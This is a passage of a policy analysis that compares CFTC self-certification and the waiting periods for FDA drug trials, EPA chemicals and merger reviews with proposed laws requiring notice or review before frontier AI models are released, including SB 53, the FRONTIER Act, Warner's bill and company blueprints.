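Exchange rules are easier to pause. On September 11, 2024, an exchange notified the CFTC of changes to its rules on communication between traders before a trade and on the handling of quotes. The changes were due to take effect on September 24, but that day CFTC staff stayed them until December 23, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Seeks Comment on Election Futures Contracts* (2024). Staff cited novel and complex issues and a possible conflict with the law, and invited public comment.

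### Do exchanges simply file sound products?

The most reassuring explanation for the low number of stays is that few filings are objectionable. Exchanges have good reason to design contracts carefully, since a contract that traders distrust earns no fees. In 1976 an advisory committee to the CFTC observed that an unsuccessful contract generally does not trade. Many weak products therefore fail without harming anyone.

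Refusals also seem to have been rare on at least one ground before self-certification existed. From 1974 to 2000 an exchange had to show that each new contract served an economic purpose, such as hedging. The CFTC says that it never prohibited a futures contract for failing this test, even as exchanges moved from farm goods into stock indexes, catastrophe insurance and temperatures. So the low rate of objections today cannot be entirely a product of the switch to certification. (Some exchanges may have dropped or changed contracts while their applications were pending, which would not count as a prohibition.)

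The quality of the filings is a reason for doubt. The CFTC complained about cursory explanations in 2011 and 2024, and in 2026 it found that many event-contract templates gave only a general description of what the exchange would list. It said this would not be enough for contracts that might involve gaming, war or another enumerated activity. An exchange can explain a good contract poorly, but a regulator that has only that explanation cannot tell whether the contract is good.

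Whether a product is sound also depends on who is judging. In June 2010 the CFTC approved contracts on the opening-weekend revenue of the film *Takers*, after finding that they were not readily susceptible to manipulation and could help the film industry manage risk. The film studios had objected, and a month later Congress banned futures on box-office receipts, so the contracts never traded. The count above excludes this case because the exchange asked for approval instead of self-certifying, but the case shows that a careful review and approval may not settle whether the public wants a product.

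Evidence of harm after listing would be better, but there is little to examine. In February 2026 Kalshi closed two cases in which it had accused its own members of trading on confidential information, and the CFTC's enforcement staff publicized them. Two cases are very little evidence about thousands of contracts. They may also have come to light because Kalshi was looking for misconduct, and a less vigilant exchange would have reported none.

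### Or do staff settle problems before filing?

Alternatively, exchanges and CFTC staff may make the important decisions in conversation before anything reaches the public record. The bitcoin launch fits this explanation well. So does Selig's annoyance with CME, which suggests that he expected exchanges to resolve novel questions with staff first. In its 2024 rule, the CFTC also invited exchanges to talk to staff before certifying if they were unsure how to meet the standards.

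If this is how the system usually works, few stays could be a sign of close supervision. An exchange that expects trouble may ask for approval or negotiate the terms in private, even though the law lets it certify and launch. In September 2024, a CFTC official complained that one of the agency's recent approvals represented a "steady erosion" of self-certification (Rosenvinge, 2024, *CFTC regulator criticises 'steady erosion' of self-certification process*).

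Exchanges may drop some products before even discussing them with the CFTC. In *Proposed CFTC Event Contract Rule Creates Uncertainty*, the law firm Steptoe argued that the proposed rule would add to a "chilling effect" on event contracts by making certification riskier. This is plausible, though Steptoe did not measure it. Whether a chilling effect is good or bad depends on which products it discourages. The ErisX withdrawal at least shows that an exchange has given up before a formal decision.

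But exchanges evidently do not always contact staff early, because they have been slow to produce the supporting analysis that staff requested after filing. Informal settlement probably explains the record better for prominent new products than for the hundreds of routine ones.

### Or can the regulator not object, or not want to?

The CFTC does lack the power to review and stay new products as it can rules. In response to the 2024 rulemaking, Better Markets asked for a ten-business-day review of new products and a stay on the same grounds as for rules, noting that the Securities and Exchange Commission already used a ten-day period for products on the security-based swap venues it regulates. Coinbase argued that the CFTC had no authority to stay or reject a certified product at all. The CFTC replied that the statute gives it a review period and a comparable stay for rules but not for products.

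Even during a public-interest review, the CFTC can only ask an exchange to stop trading, and no law requires the exchange to agree. In 2026 the CFTC provisionally concluded that it could not ban a whole class of contracts by order before anyone had filed them. It proposed to review similar contracts together, but only after an exchange had filed them.

Lack of power does not fully explain the CFTC's behaviour, which changed while the statute stayed the same. In 2021 its staff were ready to prohibit football contracts that only certain commercial participants could have traded. By 2026 the agency was allowing exchanges to offer sports contracts to the general public. The court's ruling in the Kalshi case gave it a reason to be cautious about blocking election contracts, but football fits the ordinary meaning of "gaming" much better than an election does, and the CFTC's own 2026 definition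 of the term would cover football. The more likely explanation is that the commissioners of 2026 saw less wrong with these contracts. The change may be sensible, but it means the number of objections partly reflects the views of whoever is in office.

Rule filings can help test how much it matters that the CFTC lacks some powers over products, because it has those powers over rules. If staff were worried about many products but could not delay them, they would presumably stay a noticeably larger share of rules than of products. The agency has said that objections to rules are infrequent, which suggests that staff do not stay many rules, but an objection is the last step, and an exchange may revise or withdraw a rule before then. A yearly count of rule stays would be much more informative, and the CFTC should be able to compile one from its own notices.

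### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Each of the three explanations is probably true of some filings. The first is a reasonable default for routine contracts, but the known cases involving novel and controversial contracts fit the other two better. Four kinds of evidence would help show how much each explanation contributes.

| Evidence | If exchanges file sound products | If staff settle problems first | If the regulator cannot or will not object |
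|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts that exchanges showed to staff | Few changes before filing | Many changed or abandoned after staff comments | Few changes, even where staff recorded concerns |
| Stays of exchange rules | Rare | Rare, with many rules revised early | Common if the problem is missing power over products; rare if it is unwillingness |
| Full audits of randomly chosen products after listing | Few faults | Few faults | Many faults |
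| Harm after listing | Rare | Rare | More common, especially where staff had concerns |

Random audits would be the most useful because they do not depend on complaints. The CFTC could start them using its existing power to demand evidence of compliance. Drafts and withdrawn proposals are harder to obtain, since exchanges will want to keep unreleased products confidential, but the agency could still publish yearly totals of them. It already lists its staff's meetings with outside groups about the prediction-market rules, so a similar log of meetings before filings seems feasible.

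An AI reviewer would need these records from the start because it would have far fewer cases to learn from. If it thoroughly examined 12 typical frontier releases and found nothing wrong with any, the true share of objectionable releases could still be as high as 22 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The evidence would be weaker still if the reviewer had only skimmed the filings.

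The statute could therefore require the reviewer to record, for each release, whether it tested the model, only read the filing, or did neither before the window closed. It could also require the developer to keep earlier versions of its filing and to report any release it changed, delayed or dropped after talking to the reviewer. Trade secrets might justify a delay in publishing these details, but auditors and congressional committees should have immediate access to them.

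## What waiting periods for drug trials, chemicals and mergers show

Under three older US systems, firms must also file and wait before they first test a drug on people, manufacture a new chemical, or complete a large merger. The agencies that run these systems publish more than the CFTC does about what happens after a firm files. If the agency does nothing, a drug trial or a merger can go ahead. The same was true of new chemicals until 2016, when Congress reversed the default.

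| | Drug trials | New chemicals | Mergers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the firm files | Animal studies, manufacturing data and a trial plan | A notice about the chemical, worker exposure and releases into the environment | Forms from buyer and seller about the deal and their businesses |
| First deadline | 30 days | 90 days | 30 days for most deals |
| If the agency is silent | The trial can begin | Production could begin before 2016, but cannot now | The deal can close |
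| Share stopped or examined further | 8.9% of new drug applications in fiscal 2013; 8% to 26% of biological ones since 2021 | All of them, since each now needs a finding | 9.7% investigated and 2.1% examined in depth in fiscal 2025 |
| What is known of errors | Over half the trials on hold went ahead within a year | Little, because the main figures measure delay | Courts test only the deals that agencies try to block |

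### Drug trials

The company or researcher responsible for a drug trial, called the sponsor, files an investigational new drug (IND) application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The sponsor can begin the trial 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency imposes a clinical hold. According to the FDA's *IND Application Procedures*, a hold is an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends an ongoing one, and it can cover some or all of the trials under an application.

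Under FDA procedures, reviewers must try to settle a problem with the sponsor before ordering a hold, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. A hold has no expiry date, unlike the CFTC's 90-day stay of an exchange rule. But the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997 requires the agency to answer a written request to lift a hold within 30 days and give its reasons.

In fiscal 2013 the FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research received 1,410 first-time applications and put 125 of them on hold within the 30-day waiting period. That is about one in 11, whereas the CFTC has stayed or reviewed roughly one product filing in 2,500. Reviewers most often cited manufacturing problems, followed by clinical concerns and then toxicology. More than half of the trials on hold became active within a year. Those holds may still have been justified, since the sponsor could have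 fixed a real fault in the meantime.

Hold rates vary widely by type of product. The trade publication Outsourced Pharma (2024) reports an FDA count of 126 holds among 585 new applications for cell and gene therapies from 2021 to 2023. For drugs made from plants, *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management* found that about a quarter of applications through 2020 were initially put on hold or withdrawn. A single expected stop rate for all AI releases would probably be as misleading as a single hold rate for all drugs.

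The rates can also change quickly. At the FDA center that handles biological products, holds fell from 26 percent of applications in fiscal 2021 to 13 percent in 2023, and to 8.4 percent in the first three quarters of 2024. Christopher Joneckis, an official there, credited earlier meetings with sponsors, new procedures for imposing holds and better staff training, according to RAPS's *Convergence* (2024). Earlier meetings may well have improved the applications, but new procedures and training change how reviewers treat applications of the same quality, so the fall doesn't show how much safer the proposed trials became.

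Some holds may have more to do with the deadline than with the drug. Marc Scheineson, a former FDA official, said in the Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023) that questions can start arriving on day 29, and that people suspect the agency of using them to buy time. Peter Marks, who then ran the center for biological products, acknowledged that workload contributed to the number of holds, as did inexperienced sponsors and applications that lacked key information. When busy reviewers can easily order a stop, a tight deadline may produce more stops. The CFTC has the opposite problem because it can't easily stay a new futures product.

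A company can sue the FDA over a hold, but the only example in the Pink Sheet's account ended without a ruling on the agency's reasons. The drug developer Regenxbio sued in November 2019, arguing that the FDA had imposed holds without warning or a reasoned explanation. The agency lifted the holds two months later.

### The work before the 30 days

The 30-day wait is a small part of the time a sponsor spends getting permission. The safety studies alone typically take 12 to 18 months, according to the Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Enhancing Early-Stage Drug Development in the United States* (2026). The foundation, a nonprofit that Congress created to assist the FDA, based the report on a meeting that a biotechnology trade association paid for. The participants therefore had reasons to stress the burden, but the FDA also says, in *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), that sponsors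 who fear a hold "routinely over-submit data".

The Reagan-Udall participants described how this happens. Reviewers rarely tell a sponsor to send less. A sponsor who brings a thin package to an early meeting gets no assurance it will be enough, while one who brings too much assumes the agency wanted it all. Other companies then copy the larger package as a precedent. A reviewer of frontier models could start the same cycle by praising the longest safety report it receives.

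The FDA confirms in writing that some trials may proceed but doesn't respond about others, and some investors and trial sites don't trust the silence. Sponsors reported that certain sites refused to start without a letter. They have some reason for caution, because the agency has occasionally sent comments after the 30 days were up. A company that wanted to use a new AI model in a hospital or bank might similarly ask for proof that somebody had reviewed it, even if the statute allowed release without a response.

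Under Australia's lighter system, the sponsor notifies the national regulator, which does not assess the trial's data. Ethics committees with scientific expertise do that instead, and some meet sponsors weekly to work through problems. New early-stage cancer trials in Australia rose from 18 in 2012 to 75 in 2022. Easier enrollment and lower costs also attracted sponsors, so the notification system does not account for all of the growth. Anyone who cites Australia in favor of a notice-only AI regime should also say who would do the ethics committees' work.

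The United States is also trying to move some expertise outside the FDA. Under a pilot program (FDA, 2026), research institutions will advise sponsors on preparing applications for first trials in people. The program is too new to have results.

### New chemicals before and after 2016

Before 2016, a company could start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), unless the agency found an unreasonable risk and acted on it. The Lautenberg Act of 2016, which amended the Toxic Substances Control Act, made the company wait for a formal finding on the chemical's risk. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that the EPA typically met the 90-day limit for these findings less than 10 percent of the time in reviews completed from 2017 through 2022 (GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023)).

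That figure probably understates the delays, because it leaves out unfinished reviews and the 90 days begin only when the EPA decides that a notice is complete. The agency had met its deadline for 28 of 399 chemicals, according to a chemical industry group's tracker cited in Chemical Processing's *Questions Persist on EPA’s New Chemicals Review Process*.

There is no close equivalent for the years before 2016, because the law then did not require the EPA to finish its reviews. If its staff ran out of time, the company could go ahead. Some of the backlog since 2016 therefore consists of reviews that would once have lapsed without anyone recording a missed deadline. On-time rates can't show whether the public is safer as a result.

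Congress also changed other things in 2016, so it is hard to blame the new default alone. The same Act set deadlines for evaluating chemicals already in use, starting with ten and later adding 20 more, and gave this work to the office that reviews new ones. For the first ten, the EPA met only one of the deadlines after the initial planning step. The agency also reorganized the office in October 2020. EPA officials blamed the delays mainly on a lack of resources, including staff. GAO agreed that staffing mattered but also faulted the agency for having no long-term plan to recruit and keep the people it needed.

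Critics of the industry fault the notices that companies submit. A representative of Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, an advocacy group, told Chemical Processing that the EPA had only 36 scientists for the work, and that they sometimes received little more than a chemical's name and the abstract of one company study. Drug reviewers have roughly the opposite problem, because they get too much information. Firms in both systems complain that they don't know what the agency wants. Twelve of 19 manufacturers interviewed for GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) asked for clearer explanations of the process or the information required.

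Rising demand doesn't seem to explain the backlog. The EPA received 2,623 full notices from the 2016 amendments to November 2024, or about 310 a year. In fiscal 2024 it received only 192, fewer than the 242 exemption requests it received that year. Companies may have been avoiding the full review, although a slower market for new chemicals would also reduce notices.

Sixteen of the 19 manufacturers reported delays, and six said that delays gave existing chemicals an advantage. GAO didn't choose a representative sample, but the complaint makes sense. The public list of chemicals in the United States contains more than 86,000 entries, and nobody has evaluated most of them for serious risks. Holding back a new chemical can therefore keep a more dangerous one in use. The same could happen in AI if an old model stayed on sale while its developer waited months to release a safer replacement.

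The EPA can also permit a chemical with conditions. It can issue an order that limits how the company makes or uses the chemical, and a further rule can require other companies to notify the agency before they depart from those limits. An AI reviewer could set comparable conditions on a hosted model, such as limits on who may use it.

### Mergers

Before 1976, companies often completed a merger before the government had time to examine it. The government could sue afterwards, but the cases were long, and courts were often unwilling to break up companies that had already merged. The FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* explains that Congress passed the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act so that the government could review mergers before they closed. Of the three precedents, merger review is the closest to the problem of open-weight models.

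The buyer and seller in most large deals file with both the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, and then wait 30 days. The agency handling the deal can issue a second request, a demand for more documents and data, which bars closing until 30 days after both parties have substantially complied. They can then close unless the agency persuades a court to block the deal.

The length of a second-request review depends partly on the parties, since the last 30 days don't start until they have answered the request. A buyer can also give the agency another 30 days without a second request by withdrawing its filing and resubmitting it. Parties that have received a second request often sign a timing agreement, promising not to close the deal before a certain date. Companies accept these delays because the alternative may be a deeper investigation or a lawsuit.

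In fiscal 2025 the agencies could have issued second requests in 1,944 transactions. They opened investigations into 189 of them and issued 41 second requests. The second-request rate has stayed between 1.6 and 3.0 percent for ten years, but it varies widely by deal size. In 2025 it was 21 percent for deals above $10 billion and zero for the 61 deals between $100 million and $150 million. A typical frontier model release is more like the deals above $10 billion, so an AI reviewer should plan to examine more than one filing in 50.

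Staffing also seems to affect how many deals the agencies examine. Between fiscal 2020 and 2021, the number of eligible transactions more than doubled, from 1,580 to 3,413, while second requests rose only from 48 to 66. The extra deals may have been mostly harmless, but it is at least as plausible that the same staff could not investigate twice as many.

Outsiders can check few of these decisions. The agencies took 18 enforcement actions in fiscal 2025, 16 of them against deals reported under the Act. In one case, a judge blocked a merger of the only two companies with ongoing trials of a particular heart device. In another, over coatings for medical devices, the court ruled against the FTC, though the companies had sold part of the business in response to the lawsuit. But *Agency Time Report Vol. 5* (2026), a study by the law firm Akin, found that formal agency statements covered only a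 fraction of the second-request investigations known to have closed in 2025. A later edition (Akin, 2026) reported that the reviews were getting shorter, which is good for companies but doesn't show whether the agencies are missing more problems.

Companies can ask to end the 30-day wait early, but the share of requests granted has varied widely from year to year. The agencies granted 1,107 of 1,507 requests in fiscal 2019, none of 780 in fiscal 2023, and 265 of 911 in fiscal 2025. If Congress wanted quick clearance for minor AI updates, it would be safer to write the conditions into the statute than to leave them to the reviewer's discretion.

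Merger law also shows how penalties for false certification work in practice. The Justice Department accused UnitedHealth and Amedisys, a home health company it wanted to buy for $3.3 billion, of falsely certifying that the response to its document requests was complete. Amedisys paid $1.1 million, about 0.03 percent of the deal's value. A fine on that scale would hardly deter a large AI developer. The maximum penalties can be much higher. In a case still in court, the department says the investment firm KKR could owe more than $650 million for altering and withholding documents and failing to file.

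The agencies have had trouble updating what merging companies must file. They introduced a longer form in February 2025 because they considered the previous one, which was nearly 50 years old, inadequate for modern deals. A federal court struck down the new form a year later, and an appeal is pending. Filing requirements for AI would go out of date much faster, so a statute should state clearly how far the reviewer can change them.

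### What carries over to a worldwide software release

A default in favor of release seems workable when the reviewer can get more time without first proving a violation. The FDA and the merger agencies both have this power and use it every year. The EPA's chemical review system is a warning against requiring a finding for every AI release without funding the staff to make those findings. It is weaker evidence against required findings in general, because the EPA never had a well-staffed version to compare it with.

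The second request is probably the best of the three models for extensions. The agency has to ask for information to get more time, and that time ends at a known point after the firm answers. A clinical hold can last as long as the fault does, which suits a dangerous drug but would give a reviewer of AI models great power over a product with a short commercial life.

All three systems also rely on conditions that AI lacks. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) points out that drug regulators deal with an identifiable molecule, know many of the harms to look for and can usually see that a company is running tests. An AI developer can change a model after filing and test it without the reviewer's knowledge. A model can also reach users around the world within hours of the waiting period ending, which a merger or a new chemical cannot do, though either may cause widespread harm.

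The drug precedent also applies only to trials. If the FDA does not object within 30 days, a sponsor may give a drug to a limited group of people under medical supervision, but selling it requires a separate application and the FDA's approval. The closest equivalent for AI would be a trial release to a limited number of monitored users, with a further decision before the developer offered the model to everyone or published its weights.

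## Notice before release in existing AI laws and proposals

No AI law in force in the United States requires developers to notify the government of a new model and then wait before releasing it. California requires developers to publish a report by the time of release, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois on January 1, 2027. Federal agencies can examine some models before release, but only if the developer agrees. Several proposals would make early access mandatory or let officials block a release. The closest to certification with an objection window is a 2024 Senate bill that lapsed within weeks.

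### Publication at release

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer must publish a report on a new or substantially modified model before or when deploying it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, and must publish and follow a framework for managing it. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

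A developer could comply with SB 53 by posting its report a minute before launch, so state officials might have no time to read it before the release. The law prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk, which gives the report some of the force of a certification, but the developer doesn't have to declare that the model meets a safety standard. SB 53 sets no review period and gives the state no power to object to a particular release, so official silence has no legal effect.

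One provision can work as early notice. It requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Developers often use a new model internally before releasing it, so a summary may describe a model that customers have not yet seen. But a model used internally for only six weeks could easily be released before the next summary is due.

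The American Enterprise Institute found the same core duties in New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and California's law. New York also requires large developers to register and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Registration identifies the company but gives no notice of its next model. Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028. An audit might reveal that a developer had skipped its own tests, but perhaps months after the model's release.

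The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model meets, or will meet, the threshold for "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers plan their computing budgets before training, so the notice can arrive months before release, but it contains little about whether the model is safe.

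A fuller report comes later, under a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show compliance with the Act. Signatories agree to give the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards by the time they put the model on the market. In some cases they can send the full report up to 15 business days afterwards, if they first provide an interim version. The Commission does not have to respond before the developer goes ahead. Since August 2026 it has had the power to enforce these duties, including by evaluating a model and demanding that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall it. The EU therefore has early notice and a strong power to intervene, but no fixed period for reviewing a model before release.

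### Up to 30 days of voluntary access

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under that framework, a developer can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before its planned release "to other trusted partners".

Because of those last words, the 30 days count back from the release to selected partners, whom the government helps to choose, and the public launch may come later. If partners get the model a month before the public, officials could have it two months before the public. But 30 days is the maximum, so a developer that offers five days is still within the framework. The order doesn't specify how the period applies to a developer that launches directly to the public.

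The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their cyberattack capabilities. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would be covered. This arrangement may be enough for a voluntary scheme, but a compulsory one would need a threshold that developers could apply themselves. It would also need to cover more than cyber capabilities, since a model that was mediocre at hacking could still help someone make a biological weapon.

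The order does not require developers to certify anything, and it gives officials no power to stop a release. Its section on frontier models states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. That disclaimer does not limit other laws. The export controls on Anthropic's models followed ten days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A developer that had completed the voluntary process could not have relied on the government's silence.

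### Compulsory access before release

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release. The evaluation would cover each model's capabilities, safeguards and remaining risk. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block the release. The developer would then publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

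The blueprint calls for a statutory deadline without suggesting a number of days. If CAISI missed the deadline because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty. This is the clearest rule in any of the AI proposals for what happens when the agency doesn't respond in time. It needs an exception for developers that cause the delay by giving CAISI access late, which the blueprint doesn't address. The merger rules handle this problem by starting the final waiting period only after the companies have answered the agency's questions.

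Under this scheme, a developer could still launch on schedule even if CAISI found a severe danger the day before the deadline. Publicity would deter some companies, particularly because OpenAI proposes preserving their liability for severe harms, and plaintiffs could use an ignored federal warning as evidence. That is still weak protection against a catastrophe, since the lawsuit would come after the harm. The requirement would also begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and the blueprint does not specify who would decide when it did.

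Senator Mark Warner's bill, S. 5061, would require developers to register frontier models and give the NSA their weights and runtime details at least 21 days before putting them on the market, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. Fines would start at $100,000 for each day that a developer fails to comply while the model remains available. At that minimum rate, a year of noncompliance would cost $36.5 million, which a leading developer could afford. The fines would enforce the duty to provide access and would not depend on whether the NSA finds the model dangerous.

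Giving the NSA a model's weights would let the agency test the model on its own computers, where the developer couldn't watch. It would also create another copy that a spy could steal.

Other bills have similar aims. A bill to create an AI Safety Board would have given the government 45 days of access, but opponents blocked it in the Senate in September 2026. The same month, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act. According to Mills, it would give the NSA full access to models before release to test whether they could assist cyberattacks or the development of chemical, biological or radiological weapons. An earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would put the Energy Department in charge of mandatory testing before models reach the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight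 into frontier AI*.

The proposed notice periods look fairly short. For a model due out on Monday, March 1, 2027, Warner's bill would require access by February 8, and the AI Safety Board bill would have required it by January 15. An exchange rule taking effect the same day would have to reach the CFTC by February 12. The California report could appear on March 1 itself.

### Powers to stop a model

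A June 2026 framework from Anthropic (2026) includes an explicit self-certification, in which a developer would certify to a government agency each year that it had complied with its own safety framework, with civil penalties for material misrepresentation. An exchange certifies each new product, so a CFTC official knows which contract the statement covers, but an AI developer's annual certificate might cover several models, including some it had already replaced.

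Developers would also publish a report called a system card when they released a significantly more capable model or weakened its safeguards. At least every six months they would publish a broader report on their risks. Outside evaluators would examine the models and publish their own assessment of the latest risk report. Anthropic does not propose a waiting period between publishing any of these documents and releasing a model.

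Anthropic offers lawmakers several options for enforcement. An agency could act if a developer had not completed the required reports, if an evaluator lacked independence, time or access, or if the developer's or evaluator's own assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem, and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. One option would require the agency to sue for any of these remedies, much as the merger agencies do. If catastrophe were imminent, the agency could act provisionally, but the measure would expire unless a court upheld it.

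Another option would prevent the agency from relying on its own assessment of the risk. This would guard against political interference, but if government testers discovered a danger that the developer and its evaluator had both missed, the agency might have to find fault with the evaluator's work before it could act.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out a more detailed power to stop models. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill on July 23, and Digital Policy Alert's *Testing requirement in Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation* (2026) lists it as under deliberation. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan had earlier released a broader discussion draft, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws.

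The bill repeats California's timing for release reports, which would be due "before, or concurrently with" deployment. Each report would include the developer's catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. A knowingly false statement could carry a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation, but reasonable statements made in good faith would be exempt. Large developers also could not develop or deploy a frontier model without a current registration. This resembles a license, but the registration covers only the company's names, offices, owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no grounds for rejecting it.

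Under this bill, the largest developers would each hire an outside verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department. The organization would assess the developer at least every six months, including the developer's internal use of models, and certify that the organization's own report was accurate. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. This referral is probably the Secretary's best chance of learning about a dangerous model before release, but it would depend on what the verifier was examining at the time.

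The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident involving the model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A provisional order could last 45 days and would need only a preliminary determination. A final order would need written findings, last 90 days and be renewable on new findings. A provisional order and one final order could together hold up a model for 135 days, longer than the CFTC can stay an exchange rule.

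The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. It could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Courts could not review a provisional order before the final one, except on constitutional grounds. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and willful ones could lead to prison.

These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out a repeat of the June export controls on the same grounds and make a developer's legal position more predictable than under the executive order.

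The bill would also override much of the state legislation. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside assessment or incident reports. This ban includes requirements to obtain certification or "other approval" as a condition of release, so it would probably prevent a state from trying an objection window.

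The Senate draft that Stan described in September would combine a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were leading the talks, which had not settled who would run the safety tests. They had published no text, so the draft's review period and default could not yet be compared with those of other proposals. A duty of care would at least give developers a legal standard to certify against, though a vague one.

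### The 2024 Senate bill

Mitt Romney and four other senators had proposed something much closer to an objection window in December 2024. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The process before a release had several steps:

1. The office designs a standard evaluation, limited to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. It measures how much the model adds to what a person could do without it.
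2. The developer runs the evaluation on its model and sends the office the results, along with a written notice.
3. The office may open a review, which it must finish within 90 days of accepting the notice. It can demand more material.
4. If the office finds that the developer has not sufficiently reduced the risks to national security, it may prohibit the release. It must notify the developer within five days of completing the review and explain its decision.
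5. The developer can request a second review, also limited to 90 days, or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who has another 90.

The office could choose which models to review, so it would not need to reach a finding on every one. That would avoid part of the trouble the EPA has had with new chemicals since 2016. But, as at the EPA, the 90 days would start only when the office accepted the notice, so an overloaded office could delay the start.

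The developer would submit test results without certifying that the model complied with the law. The office could prohibit a release but had no separate power to pause it temporarily, and the bill's section on reviews set no consequence for a missed deadline. A developer that lost two reviews and then an appeal could wait about nine months for a final answer, by which time it might well have a newer model to release.

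### Which models and updates would need a filing

The laws and proposals differ in which models they cover. The state laws, the FRONTIER Act and the 2024 bill all use a threshold of 10^26 operations. Anthropic's proposal starts at 10^25, the figure in the EU's Act, but covers only companies with large AI revenues or research budgets. Warner's bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) has no computing threshold. It covers a model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. This definition is closer to the actual risk than a computing threshold is, but a developer can't easily know everything its model could be modified to do.

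CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares US state bills with international rules, warns that disagreements over definitions and scope have often delayed legislation. Definitions can also become outdated. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its computing threshold by regulation but not lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models below the threshold, only Congress could extend the law to cover them. Anthropic expects this may happen and suggests adding a threshold based on capabilities.

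Updates raise a similar problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must publish a new report when it significantly changes how it deploys a model, if the change requires a new risk assessment. The bill gives the release of weights as an example, so a company that already sold access to a hosted model would have to publish a new report by the day it released the weights. It would not have to wait for anyone to read the report, even though it could not recall the weights once people had downloaded them.

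Under Anthropic's criteria, a release with materially weaker safeguards needs a new system card even if the model is no more capable than an earlier one. Drafters should copy this, because a filter can affect a release's risk as much as the model does. OpenAI wants the law to set thresholds for evaluating later versions but doesn't propose any. If the law imposes a waiting period, it should exempt urgent safety fixes, much as the CFTC exempts emergency rules.

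### The regimes side by side

The table gives each regime's status in December 2026. The first two rows repeat the CFTC's procedures for comparison.

| Regime and status | What the firm files or certifies | Time before release | Power to stop a release | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFTC product filing (in force) | Certifies that the product complies with the law | One business day | Stay only during a false-certification case or a petition to change terms | Trading starts |
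| CFTC rule filing (in force) | Certifies that the rule complies with the law | Ten business days | 90-day stay, then an objection | Rule takes effect |
| California SB 53 (in force); New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 (effective January 1, 2027) | Publishes safety information | None | None specific to a release | Release goes ahead |
| EU AI Act (in force) and code of practice (voluntary) | Notifies the Commission of a powerful model; signatories add a risk report by release | No fixed wait | Can demand restriction, withdrawal or recall | Release goes ahead |
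| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Gives access to the model | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get it | None under the order | Release goes ahead |
| OpenAI blueprint (company proposal) | Submits the model to CAISI | A deadline, with no number given | None | Release goes ahead |
| Anthropic framework (company proposal) | Certifies compliance with its safety framework each year; publishes a system card at release | None | Ban on further models or limits on existing ones, possibly through a court | Release goes ahead |
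| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Publishes a report | None | Emergency orders of 45 and 90 days | Release goes ahead |
| Warner bill (proposed) | Registers the model and gives the NSA its weights | 21 days | Fines for failing to comply | Release can follow the 21 days |
| Senate draft (reported, no text) | Not settled | Not settled | Power to block, with a court challenge | Not settled |
| 2024 Senate bill (lapsed) | Sends test results and a notice | Up to 90 days for a review | Prohibition after a review | Review section sets no default |

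### Which proposal comes closest

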